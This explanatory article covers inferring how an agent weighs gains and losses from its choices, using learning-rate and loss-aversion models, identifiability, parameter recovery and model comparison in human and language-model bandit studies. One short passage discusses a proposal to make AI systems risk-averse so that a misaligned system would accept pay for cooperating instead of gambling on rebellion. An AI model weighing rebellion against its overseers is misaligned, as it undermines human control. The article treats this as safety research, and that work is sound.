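# Inferring how an AI agent weighs gains and losses from its behaviour alone

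## What is a hidden reward weighting, and what would it take to identify one?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. The agent need not treat gains and losses evenly. It may count a loss of one point as heavily as a gain of two, or hardly register losses at all. An agent's reward weight is the factor by which it scales a gain or a loss before learning from it or using it to choose. Its loss-aversion weight, λ, is the weight on losses divided by the weight on gains of the same size. An outside observer sees only the agent's choices and their outcomes, and has to infer the weights from those.

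Inferring the weighting from an agent's choices can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two agents each play a pair of slot machines that pay either +1 or −1 on every play. Agent A counts each payout at its actual value. Agent B has a loss-aversion weight of 2, so it counts a payout of −1 as −2. B's estimates of the two machines end up one and a half times as far apart as A's. But if B's choices are also less sensitive to its estimates by the same factor, and B starts from a slightly lower estimate, the two agents choose each machine with exactly the same probability on every trial.

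Suppose both agents can now either walk away with 0 or play a machine that they know wins 60% of the time. The machine is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to A and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to B, so A will mostly play and B will mostly walk away. Someone who had watched only the earlier game could not have predicted this difference.

Such predictions matter for AI systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that developers should train systems to prefer $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system with such preferences would tend to accept modest pay for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Forethought suggests that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their systems already are.

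An observer may also want to check what training produced. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to give four open language models a precise degree of risk aversion, at which a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38. They tested the result by having the models choose between gambles. Two models from the Gemma family took on the trait readily, and two from the Qwen family much less so. The larger Gemma model overshot the target and was too cautious every time on gambles close to the point of indifference.

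The risk-averse agent that Dhoot and colleagues and Forethought have in mind values each further dollar less than the last, which is different from having a high λ. The choice between $40 and the coin flip contains no losses, so an agent that counts losses double but is otherwise neutral about risk would take the coin flip, which is worth $50 on average. When a gamble can end in either a gain or a loss, though, an agent might refuse it for either reason, and an observer can't tell which from the refusal alone.

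### The basic learning model

Researchers usually study gains and losses with a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees the outcome. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version with two slot machines and 1,000 trials as its running example. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8; otherwise they pay 0.

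The standard model of a learner in this task keeps an expected value V for each option. After choosing option a and receiving reward r, the learner computes a prediction error, the reward received minus the value it expected:

δ = r − V(a)

It then moves its expectation part of the way towards the outcome:

V(a) ← V(a) + α·δ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error added to the expected value V. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, a first win of 1 gives a prediction error of 1 and raises V to 0.1. A second win of 1 gives a smaller error of 0.9, because V is already 0.1, and raises V to 0.19.

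A further rule turns values into choices. The softmax rule gives each option a probability that rises with its value:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(k)), summing over all options k

The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow value. Once the learner values the two machines at 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses the better one 95% of the time with a β of 5, but only 65% of the time with a β of 1. At β = 0 it chooses at random.

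In an exact version of the opening example, A and B share a learning rate. A starts from values of 0 and has β = 3, while B starts from values of −0.5 and has β = 2. Each outcome as B counts it is 1.5 times the outcome as A counts it, minus 0.5, and the update rule preserves this relation in their values. The gap between B's two values is therefore 1.5 times the gap between A's, and multiplying each agent's gap by its β gives the same result for both, since 2 × 1.5 = 3.

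### Where an asymmetry can sit

The model offers three places to put an uneven treatment of gains and losses.

An asymmetry between gains and losses can enter through the reward signal. The agent multiplies the reward r by one weight for gains and another for losses before it computes the prediction error. *Motivational learning biases are differentially modulated by genetic determinants*, a study of how people learn from wins and losses, fitted such a model, with separate sensitivities to rewards and punishments and a single learning rate. This model outperformed the simpler variants. But none of the six candidate models had separate learning rates, so the comparison could not have attributed the asymmetry to the learning rates even if that was its source.

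The asymmetry can also be in the update. The agent registers the outcome at its true size but applies one learning rate, α+, when the outcome is better than expected and another, α−, when it is worse. *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans* used such a model to test whether people with an inherited movement disorder take more risks because they learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives a more general version that applies a utility function to the whole prediction error, which produces different attitudes to risk for gains and for losses. Separate learning rates are the special case in which that function is two straight lines that meet at zero.

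Alternatively, the agent may learn equally from gains and losses but weigh them differently when it chooses. In the models of *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, people learn the probability of reward and the probability of punishment for each option, and can then give the two different weights in the decision. The models compared in that study include ones with asymmetric learning rates, asymmetric sensitivities, and both. The choice rule can also include tendencies unrelated to learned value, such as the bias towards acting over holding back in the model from *Motivational learning biases*.

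The three can closely resemble one another over a few trials. In this example, a learner with α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0 loses 1 twice on an option and then wins 1. The table gives the value that enters its choice after each outcome, and then the probability that it picks this option over one worth 0, with β = 5.

| Where losses count double | After one loss | After two losses | After the win | Probability of choosing it |
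|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (even-handed) | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 41% |
| Reward signal (−1 counts as −2) | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.24 | 23% |
| Update (α− = 0.2) | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.22 | 25% |
| Choice rule (negative values doubled) | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.14 | 33% |

After one loss, the three asymmetric learners are identical. After three outcomes, an observer would need a great many repetitions to tell 23% from 25%. The learners do differ in the long run. On a machine that always loses, the learner with the doubled reward signal ends at a value of −2, while the learner with the doubled learning rate reaches −1 faster than an even-handed learner and stays there.

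Writers often treat an asymmetry in one part of a model as if it were in another. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with separate positive and negative learning rates and adds that a larger negative rate can be read as "relatively greater sensitivity to losses or non-rewards". The outcomes in that task are 0 and 1, so nobody loses anything, and the parameter controls how far a disappointing outcome shifts an expectation. An agent with a larger negative rate may or may not also weigh losses more heavily.

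"Worse than expected" is also different from "a loss". In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, some pairs of options lead only to a loss of 1 or to 0, and the model gives these options a starting value of −0.5. A first outcome of 0 therefore produces a positive prediction error of 0.5, and α+ governs how the learner updates. With a starting value of 0, the same outcome would produce no prediction error.

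### What reward means for different agents

So far "reward" has meant a number that arrives after each choice and changes the agent. This describes an agent that is still learning by updating its stored values or network weights, including a language model during some forms of training. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the developer draws a batch of problems, has the model generate several answers to each, scores each answer (often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect), and updates the model on the normalised scores. A developer can deliberately make this update asymmetric by weighting good and bad answers differently. *EAPO* (2026) reports training runs that held the weight on good answers at 1 and varied the weight on bad ones from 0.05 to 5, then runs that did the reverse. The weight on bad answers mostly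 determined how well the model could end up performing and how much it explored, while the weight on good answers determined how stably training converged. The developer knows the size of this asymmetry, but it is a property of the training procedure and does not establish whether the finished model treats gains and losses unevenly in its own decisions.

Once training has finished, the agent no longer receives rewards and acts on a policy, a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Reward" can then mean either the function that the developer used in training or a function that would explain the agent's behaviour if the agent were pursuing it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the second kind from behaviour, assuming that the agent does pursue it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work together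 with its older counterpart in economics, and identify a challenge for both fields, which is that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour. The difficulty also arises with language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that training on human feedback leaves the reward functions that govern a model's behaviour hidden, and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses the ambiguity by estimating a distribution over possible objectives instead of a single one.

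A language model can also play a bandit task through its prompt. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) told Claude v1.3 that it was visiting casinos, listed what each machine had paid so far ("Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars"), and asked which machine it would play next. After each choice, they added the new outcome to the list and asked again. Claude's choices improved through in-context learning, meaning that it adapted to information in its prompt while its network weights stayed fixed. They then fitted the learning model above, with its α+ and α−, to the choices.

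In that set-up, the reward is a few words of text. The model did not receive the 0.5 dollars, and no training algorithm scored it for winning them. Whatever reward shaped the model came earlier and may have had nothing to do with casinos. A fitted α+ therefore describes how the next choice depends on the outcomes in the list, but it does not measure how training weighted success and failure. The fit also does not show that the model computes prediction errors, and Schubert and colleagues caution that some other process might explain the pattern they found.

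In the same study, Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on many bandit tasks, with the payouts as the training reward, and then tested them with their weights fixed. The numbers in these networks' histories are therefore the quantity that training maximised, but an observer cannot assume this of a general-purpose language model.

### Identifiable in principle, identifiable in practice

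A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values predict the same behaviour. Identifiability depends on the model and the task, so more data of the same kind cannot change it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) analyses what could be recovered in the ideal case of infinite, exhaustive samples. A parameter that cannot be identified in that case cannot be identified by any real experiment of the same design.

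The basic learning model contains such a failure. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) let the agent scale every reward by a factor γ before learning from it. If the agent's values start at 0, this makes them all γ times as large. The softmax rule multiplies values by β, so choices depend only on the product of β and γ. (van Maanen and Miletić write the combination as a ratio, but their update rule implies the product.) An agent with γ = 2 and β = 3 therefore behaves exactly like one with γ = 1 and β = 6. Modellers usually fix γ at 1 without saying so and then read β as a measure of how much an agent explores, although it could equally reflect how much the agent cares about the rewards. The learning rate α doesn't have this problem, because rescaling the rewards leaves it unchanged.

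Scaling all rewards by the same factor does not make an agent weigh gains and losses differently. Depending on the task, λ can sometimes be identified where γ cannot. Agents A and B were indistinguishable when the only outcomes were +1 and −1. If the task also has an outcome of 0, which both agents value at 0, no single stretch and shift turns A's values into B's.

In practice, identifying a parameter also requires enough data to estimate it. Two values may predict different behaviour, but the difference may be too small to notice. With machines worth 0.8 and 0.2 again, a learner with β = 10 picks the worse one about 2.5 times in 1,000 trials, and a learner with β = 20 practically never does. In a run of 100 trials, both will most likely pick the better machine every time. Because β is hard to estimate from choices that hardly vary, this is a problem for studying language models, which can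 settle on one option and stay there. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fits the basic model to language models' choices and also counts the runs in which a language model picked the same option at least 80% of the time.

The usual check is parameter recovery, which means simulating choices from known parameters and seeing whether the fit returns them. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the two-machine task, drawing a new α and β each time. The estimates of β were good when β was between roughly 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both β and α were worse. They also advise checking whether the recovered parameters are correlated when the true ones were not, since that indicates that the fit is trading one off against the other.

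Poor recovery can come from noise or from a model with more parameters than the choices can support, and rerunning the test without noise helps to tell which. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* did this for a task in which people chose between pairs of items. Without noise, the estimates of the items' average value improved, so their poor recovery had mostly been due to noise. The estimates of how much the items' values varied stayed mediocre, which suggested that the model had too many parameters.

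Good recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated agent runs on the same model that the researcher then fits. Wilson and Collins call this a best-case scenario. A model in which agents take outcomes at face value will easily pass a recovery test on the +1 and −1 machines. Fitted to agent B, it will return the right learning rate and a β of 3 and describe every choice as well as any model could, but the fit won't show that B counts its losses double.

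## How are separate learning rates and reward weights fitted to choices?

To fit a model to an agent's choices, a researcher writes equations that give the probability of each choice based on earlier choices and outcomes, then searches for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The search can find an asymmetry between gains and losses only if the equations allow for one.

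### Models with separate learning rates

The simplest asymmetric model changes one step of the basic learning model. The prediction error is still δ = r − V(a), but its sign now determines which learning rate applies:

V(a) ← V(a) + α+·δ, if δ > 0

V(a) ← V(a) + α−·δ, if δ < 0

The softmax rule then turns values into choice probabilities as before. In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) call learners optimistic if α+ is greater than α− and pessimistic if it is smaller. The model reduces to the basic one when the two rates are equal, so its best fit can never be worse than the basic model's, even for an agent whose true rates are the same.

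Some experiments also show participants what the unchosen option would have paid. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, extended the model to such tasks with a second pair of rates. The chosen option c and the unchosen option u each have their own prediction error:

V(c) ← V(c) + αc+·δc if δc > 0, or V(c) + αc−·δc if δc < 0

V(u) ← V(u) + αu+·δu if δu > 0, or V(u) + αu−·δu if δu < 0

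An outcome favours the agent's choice if the chosen option does better than expected or the unchosen one does worse. The confirmation-bias version of the model uses one rate for both of these cases and another for the two cases that count against the choice:

αCON = αc+ = αu−

αDIS = αc− = αu+

Suppose both options start at 0, αCON is 0.4 and αDIS is 0.1. The agent picks A, wins 1 point and sees that B would have lost 1. A's value rises to 0.4 and B's falls to −0.4, which puts A ahead by 0.8. If A had lost 1 and B would have won 1, A's value would have fallen to −0.1 and B's would have risen to 0.1, which puts B ahead by only 0.2. If both rates were 0.25, the gap would be 0.5 in either case.

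Such a bias isn't necessarily a mistake. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated learners on a wide range of two-option tasks and found that a confirmation bias raised average reward when choices were noisy. The bias tends to exaggerate the difference between the better and the worse option, so noise in the choice rule is less likely to make the learner pick the worse one.

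### Models with unequal reward weights

The other family of models puts the asymmetry in the reward. The agent first converts each payoff into a utility:

u(r) = r^ρ, if r ≥ 0

u(r) = −λ·(−r)^ρ, if r < 0

The loss-aversion weight λ scales the losses, and ρ sets the curvature. When ρ is 1, utility is proportional to the payoff. When ρ is below 1, each further point adds less than the one before. If ρ is 0.5 and λ is 2, a gain of 100 has a utility of 10 and a loss of 100 has a utility of −20, so a loss of only 25 cancels a gain of 100. In the simplest version, the agent learns from u(r) as it would from r, with the prediction error δ = u(r) − V(a).

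Estimating both parameters requires a task that has losses and payoffs of different sizes. If every payoff is +1 or −1, ρ has no effect, because 1 to any power is 1. If every payoff is 0 or 1, neither ρ nor λ has any effect. The Iowa Gambling Task meets both requirements. Players draw repeatedly from four decks of cards. Every draw brings a reward, and some also bring a penalty. Two of the decks offer larger rewards but leave the player worse off in the long run.

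Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used a model of this family, the prospect valence learning model, to compare 120 people with five language models on the task. It has four parameters: the curvature (which they write as α and call outcome sensitivity), λ, a choice consistency that plays the part of β, and a "learning rate" A. The last of these is easy to misread. Their version of the model uses a decay rule, which in its standard form has no prediction error at all. After each draw, the value of every deck shrinks to a fraction A of what it was, and the chosen deck gains the utility of the new card:

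V(k) ← A·V(k) for every deck k, then V(a) ← V(a) + u(r) for the chosen deck a

A high A therefore makes old outcomes keep their influence for longer, which is the opposite of what a high learning rate does in the basic learning model.

The two families of models also differ in how they handle a gain that is smaller than expected. If a player expects 80 from a deck and receives 50, a two-rate model uses α− for the update, but a utility model doesn't apply λ, because 50 is still a gain.

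### From choices to a likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that the model with those values gives to the agent's actual choices. Suppose an agent chooses option A over option B four times in a row, and its first three outcomes are a win followed by two losses. A win is a reward of 1, and a "loss" is a reward of 0. Both options start at a value of 0.5, and β is 5.

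Take a learner with α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1. The two options start level, so it picks A first with probability 0.5. The win produces a prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises A to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. B stays at 0.5, as the agent never sees what it pays. With two options, the softmax rule depends only on the gap between them, so the probability of choosing A again is

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (0.7 − 0.5))) = 0.731

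The first loss then produces a prediction error of −0.7 and lowers A to 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the second lowers it to 0.567. The table compares this learner with one that uses a single learning rate of 0.25.

| Choice of A | Outcome just before | Value of A, two rates | Probability of choosing A | Value of A, one rate | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
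| Second | win | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.651 |
| Third | loss | 0.630 | 0.657 | 0.469 | 0.461 |
| Fourth | loss | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.352 | 0.323 |
| All four (product) | | | 0.140 | | 0.048 |

The outcome of the fourth choice doesn't enter the calculation, since it could only affect a fifth.

The first setting makes the four choices about 2.9 times as probable as the second. Most of the difference comes from the two choices that follow a loss. By then the one-rate learner values A below B and would switch more often, whereas the two-rate learner has barely lowered its estimate of A's value.

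This ratio would make it 2.9 times as likely that the agent learns more from wins only if the two settings were equally plausible beforehand and nothing else were possible. A rate of 0.25 also represents even-handed learners poorly, because the single rate that best fits these choices is 0, which describes an agent that never learns and picks A half the time. That rate gives a likelihood of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and cuts the ratio to 2.2. An agent that simply tends to repeat its last choice would also produce four As in a row.

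### From the likelihood to an estimate

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the combination of parameter values with the highest likelihood. Since the product of many probabilities is tiny, software adds their logarithms instead, which gives the same estimates. In the four-choice example with β held at 5, the search ends at α+ = 1 and α− = 0, where the likelihood is 0.395. If β can also vary, it has no best value, because the likelihood keeps rising towards 0.5 as β grows without limit, and α+ has less and less effect on the likelihood.

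Estimates often fall at the edge of the permitted range when data are scarce. Maximum a posteriori estimation makes them less extreme by multiplying the likelihood by a prior, the distribution of how plausible each parameter value was before the data. Palminteri and colleagues used a nearly flat prior for learning rates that falls to zero at exactly 0 and 1, and a prior for β that makes very large values improbable. They gave every learning rate the same prior to avoid favouring one, although even identical priors can distort the gap between two rates. With their prior on the learning rates and β still at 5, the estimates for the four choices are about 0.90 and 0.05.

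A researcher with many participants can also estimate the prior from the data, an approach called hierarchical Bayes. Xia, Master and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, assumed that each participant's learning rate came from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1, and estimated the centre and spread of that distribution together with the individual rates. The combined equations have no exact solution, so the software draws thousands of samples from the range of plausible parameter values. The less information a participant's choices carry, the closer their estimate ends up to the group's average. Sharing a distribution in this way makes individual estimates more stable, but it can also make them more alike than the participants really are.

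### Comparing the models

Because the two-rate model contains the one-rate model, a better fit doesn't justify the second rate by itself. Researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for each parameter:

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices and L the highest likelihood that the model reaches. A lower BIC is better. For the four choices, again with β held at 5, BIC is 6.9 for one rate and 4.6 for two, so it favours two rates despite the penalty for the extra parameter. Four choices are far too few for this to be strong evidence, because BIC is an approximation that relies on large samples.

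Researchers can also convert BIC values into probabilities. In their study of Claude v1.3, Schubert and colleagues computed exp(−BIC/2) for each model and divided it by the sum over all models. In the four-choice example, this would give the two-rate model a probability of 76%. The calculation assumes that all the models were equally probable at the start, and the probabilities always add up to 100% across the models the researcher included. If none of them describes the agent well, the least bad one can still get nearly 100%.

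### What the method found in people

Lefebvre and colleagues fitted the one-rate and two-rate models to people's choices between pairs of abstract symbols. Each symbol paid €0.50 on either 25% or 75% of trials, and each participant made 96 choices. In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, the worse outcome was €0. The average α+ was 0.36 and the average α− was 0.22. Average BIC fell from 99.4 with one rate to 93.6 with two. Adding the second rate improved prediction modestly, raising the model's probability for a participant's actual choice from roughly 63% to 66%.

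The average also combines two different patterns. The two-rate model had the better BIC for 25 of the 50 participants, and the one-rate model did for the other 25. α− averaged 0.04 in the first group, while the two rates were about equal in the second.

The groups behaved differently when both symbols paid off only 25% of the time, so neither was the better choice. Participants in the two-rate group chose their favourite of the two 73% of the time, compared with 62% in the other group. For the two-rate group, choices simulated from the fitted one-rate model gave a rate of only 59%, while the two-rate model gave 69%. This check is more informative than BIC alone because it shows which behaviour the simpler model fails to reproduce.

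In a second experiment with 35 people, the worse outcome was a loss of €0.50. The rates still differed, at 0.45 against 0.18. Lefebvre and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry depends on whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, not on whether it is a gain or a loss. But each experiment had only two possible outcomes, and the better one was always better than expected, so neither experiment's data alone could separate the two explanations.

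The study also left open whether people learn more from good news in general or from news that supports their choice. Palminteri and colleagues tested this with two groups of 20 people, who made 192 choices for gains and losses of one point. One group saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and again learned more from positive prediction errors. The other group also saw the outcome of the unchosen option, and for that option they showed the reverse pattern, learning more when it did worse than expected.

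The second group's average BIC was 155.0 for the confirmation-bias model, 162.0 for the model with four free rates, and 165.2 for a model with perseveration. The four-rate model had a higher likelihood than the confirmation-bias model, as it must, but its two extra rates added a penalty of 2 × ln(192) = 10.5 points, while the better fit lowered the BIC by only 3.5. Splitting the rates only by the sign of the prediction error did worse than using a single rate, at 180.7 against 179.1, so a general preference for good news does not explain these data.

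Palminteri and colleagues also tested parameter recovery, and the correlations between true and recovered parameters ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. When they simulated learners with no bias, the fit correctly returned equal learning rates. The fitting procedure therefore doesn't create the asymmetry by itself, at least if the model is right.

If people favour outcomes that support their own choices, the asymmetry in how they learn from positive and negative prediction errors should depend on having made a choice. *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (Chambon, Théro and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments that mixed free choices with forced ones, in which participants had to take a predetermined option. Participants learned more from positive than from negative prediction errors after free choices, but about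 equally from both after forced ones. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary from the École normale supérieure, where some of the research took place, suggests that people interpret events differently depending on how much control they believe they have.

A later review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports that learning rates generally show the same asymmetry across contexts and species. The two-rate model also remains a standard candidate in animal research. For example, *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* includes it as "optimistic Q-learning".

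### A learning rate that could not be recovered

The adolescent study by Xia and colleagues shows that the best-fitting model can contain a parameter that nobody should interpret. They asked 297 people aged 8 to 30 to learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right flower produced a "Win!" worth 1 point 80% of the time, and the wrong one did so 20% of the time. Otherwise participants saw "Lose!" and got 0 points. Each participant had 120 trials. The researchers excluded people who seemed not to understand the task or not to be paying attention, which left 264 for the analysis.

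Xia and colleagues compared models with one learning rate, with two, and with α− fixed at 0, each with and without forgetting (a gradual drift of the values back to 0.5). They used WAIC, a criterion similar to BIC but suited to hierarchical models. The model with two free rates and forgetting had the best WAIC. However, its fitted values of α− were very close to 0, and α− failed the parameter recovery check.

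Tiny learning rates are hard to tell apart because they change behaviour so little. Suppose a learner with β = 5 values one option at 0.7 and the other at 0.5, chooses the better one and gets 0. The probability that it will choose that option again is 72% if α− is 0.01 and 71% if α− is 0.03. An observer would need thousands of such choices to distinguish the two. In further simulations by Xia and colleagues, α− was recoverable when its true values were higher, so the failure came from the participants' low α− values and not from a flaw in the equations.

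They therefore set α− to 0 and based their analysis on the model with the next-best WAIC, which had forgetting and a single learning rate, for wins. Its parameters could be recovered, and choices simulated from it resembled the participants' choices more closely. Their conclusions about α+, β and forgetting were the same under both models.

This was a reasonable fix for a study of how learning changes with age, but it limits the study's evidence on asymmetry. The fits support the broad claim that participants learned little or nothing from "Lose!", since a substantial α− would probably have been recoverable. But they can't show which participants had a larger α−, or whether α− changed with age. The final model can't measure the asymmetry either, because it assumes the most extreme asymmetry possible.

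Even a well-recovered α− might not describe a participant outside the butterfly task. The same participants also did a task in which the correct option switched from time to time, where negative feedback was crucial for noticing a switch. Xia and colleagues conclude that the task's stability greatly changed the strategies people used.

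## Can unequal learning rates be told apart from unequal reward sizes?

An observer can detect unequal learning rates from choices because they make the effect of one outcome depend on the outcome that follows it, which reweighting gains and losses never does. The reward weights are harder to infer. In a task with only two outcomes, enough choices will determine the learning rates α+ and α−, but not the reward weight λ unless the observer also knows what the agent expected of the options before trying them.

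### Two changes that leave every choice the same

We can't tell the scale of an agent's rewards apart from its β using only its choices, as van Maanen and Miletić's agent showed for values that start at 0. This also holds for any other starting values, and for two learning rates as well as one. Multiplying the rewards and starting values by a positive number c multiplies every value and prediction error by c. The errors keep their signs, so the same learning rates apply, and dividing β by c restores the original probability of every choice.

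If we instead add a constant to both outcomes and to the starting values, the prediction error r − V(a) stays the same because the constant cancels. Every value is higher by that constant on every trial, so the differences that the softmax rule uses are unchanged.

Suppose an agent registers a win as +1 and a loss as −2, and starts from values of 0. A second agent has 0.5 added to each of these numbers, so it registers +1.5 and −1.5 and starts from 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, a loss takes the first agent's value to −0.4 and the second's to 0.1. A win on the next play takes them to −0.12 and 0.38. The values always stay 0.5 apart, so the two agents choose alike, even though the first has a λ of 2 and the second has a λ of 1 and is somewhat optimistic about machines it hasn't tried.

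More generally, let g be the size of a win as the agent registers it, l the size of a loss, and V₀ the starting value. Besides the learning rates, choices depend on only two combinations of these quantities and β:

β·(g + l) and s = (V₀ + l) / (g + l)

The first is the distance between the two outcomes, scaled by β. The second is the position of the starting value between the worse outcome (s = 0) and the better one (s = 1). Both agents above have an s of 2/3. For any λ an observer proposes, some starting value gives the same s with α+ and α− unchanged, so λ is not identifiable when the starting value is free.

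Scaling doesn't change the ratio of losses to gains, so only the added constant distorts λ. For example, adding 0.5 to +1 and −2 changes the ratio from 2 to 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports the corresponding result about scaling for inverse reinforcement learning, which is that the inference is robust to any error in the temperature when the agent follows a softmax-type rule.

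In some tasks, though, the constant affects behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from the routes and activities they choose, points out that a constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. An agent that can stop early compares the value of going on with the value of stopping, and a constant added to each step's reward changes that comparison. Agents A and B could be told apart for a similar reason when they had the option to walk away with 0.

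The answer also depends on what the observer wants to know. The formal definition of identifiability in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* requires only that the data suffice to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. An observer of a two-outcome bandit task can meet a similar standard for that task without learning anything about λ.

### Recovering the reward weights

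If the observer knows that the agent starts from 0, the ambiguity disappears. Then s = l / (g + l), which rearranges to

λ = l / g = s / (1 − s)

and an s of 2/3 gives a λ of 2. This answer is only as good as the assumption about the starting value. Consider an agent that takes wins of 1 and losses of 1 at face value but starts from 1/3. It also has an s of 2/3, so an observer who assumed a start of 0 would record an even-handed agent as counting losses double.

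An estimate of λ from two outcomes also depends mainly on the first few plays of each machine, because each play multiplies the starting value's share of the agent's current estimate by 1 − α. With a learning rate of 0.25, that share is 6% after ten plays, so a thousand further plays of the same machines add almost nothing. New machines would help, provided the agent starts with the same expectation for each.

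Adding a third outcome, such as the 0 that would tell agents A and B apart, works better. If the machines pay +1, 0 or −1, an agent with a λ of 2 registers these as 1, 0 and −2, so the gap between losing and getting 0 is twice the gap between getting 0 and winning. Scaling all three values or adding a constant to them doesn't change that ratio. The observer doesn't need to know the starting value, and late choices are as useful as early ones.

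With three outcomes, though, loss aversion can still look like a general tendency to value each further point less than the last. If an agent values every point half as much as the one before, without treating 0 differently, the gap between −1 and 0 is also worth twice the gap between 0 and +1. A payoff of +2 would distinguish this agent from a loss-averse one, because the step from +1 to +2 is worth as much as the step from 0 to +1 to the loss-averse agent, but only half as much to the other.

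### How successive outcomes reveal the learning rates

For an agent with a single learning rate, past outcomes simply add up. After two plays of an option with outcomes r₁ and r₂, its value is

V = (1 − α)²·V₀ + α·(1 − α)·r₁ + α·r₂

No term contains both outcomes, so r₁ contributes the same amount whatever r₂ is. This holds for any λ and any curvature, because they only change the values used for r₁ and r₂.

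With two learning rates, how much the first outcome contributes to the final value depends on the second outcome. The agent keeps a fraction 1 − α+ of the old value after a win and 1 − α− after a loss. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, the value starts at 0, α+ is 0.4 and α− is 0.1. A win on the first play raises the value to 0.4. If the second play is also a win, 60% of this remains, so the first win contributes 0.24 to the final value. If the second play is a loss, 90% remains, so the first win contributes 0.36.

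The table shows the option's value after each possible pair of outcomes and the probability that the agent plays it a third time, when the alternative is worth 0.3 and β is 5.

| Outcomes | Value, rates 0.4 and 0.1 | Probability of repeating | Value, single rate 0.25 | Probability of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 0.64 | 85% | 0.44 | 67% |
| Loss, win | 0.40 | 62% | 0.25 | 44% |
| Win, loss | 0.36 | 57% | 0.19 | 36% |
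| Loss, loss | 0.00 | 18% | 0.00 | 18% |

In 2018, Kentaro Katahira proposed a regression test based on this effect, which *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, by Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, describes and re-examines. The test uses trials where the agent has just chosen the same option twice in a row. A regression uses the two rewards and their interaction to predict whether the agent will choose that option again. The interaction measures how much the effect of the older reward depends on the newer one. It should be negative if α+ is larger than α−, as in the table, where the early win matters less when another win follows, and positive if α− is larger. Vidal-Perez and colleagues find that a tendency to repeat choices limits what the test can show, as the next section discusses.

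The comparison has to use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repeating to the probability of switching. Under the softmax rule, log-odds are β times the difference in value, so the effects of outcomes add in log-odds whenever they add in value. In the single-rate columns, the early win raises the probability of repeating by 23 percentage points when a win follows and by 18 when a loss follows, which would look like an interaction even though the agent has none. In log-odds, the early win adds 0.94 in both cases. For the two-rate agent, it adds 1.2 before a win and 1.8 before a loss, an interaction of −0.6.

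An interaction of −0.6 is large, but a small sample won't reveal it reliably. With the probabilities in the table, an observer would need roughly 250 examples of each of the four sequences for the interaction to reach twice its standard error. A likelihood fit needs fewer choices because it also uses longer runs of outcomes and the trials on which the agent switched.

Slow learners are much harder to classify. When the value starts at 0, the interaction in value is

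−α+·(α+ − α−)

The interaction is −0.12 for learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1, and −0.0012 for rates of 0.04 and 0.01. Making both rates ten times smaller shrinks the interaction a hundredfold, even though the ratio between them is unchanged. If the slower learner also had a β ten times as high, so that a single win moved its choices as much as before, the interaction in log-odds would still be −0.06, a tenth of the faster learner's. The required number of trials grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the test would need about a hundred times as many.

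### What an option is worth in the long run

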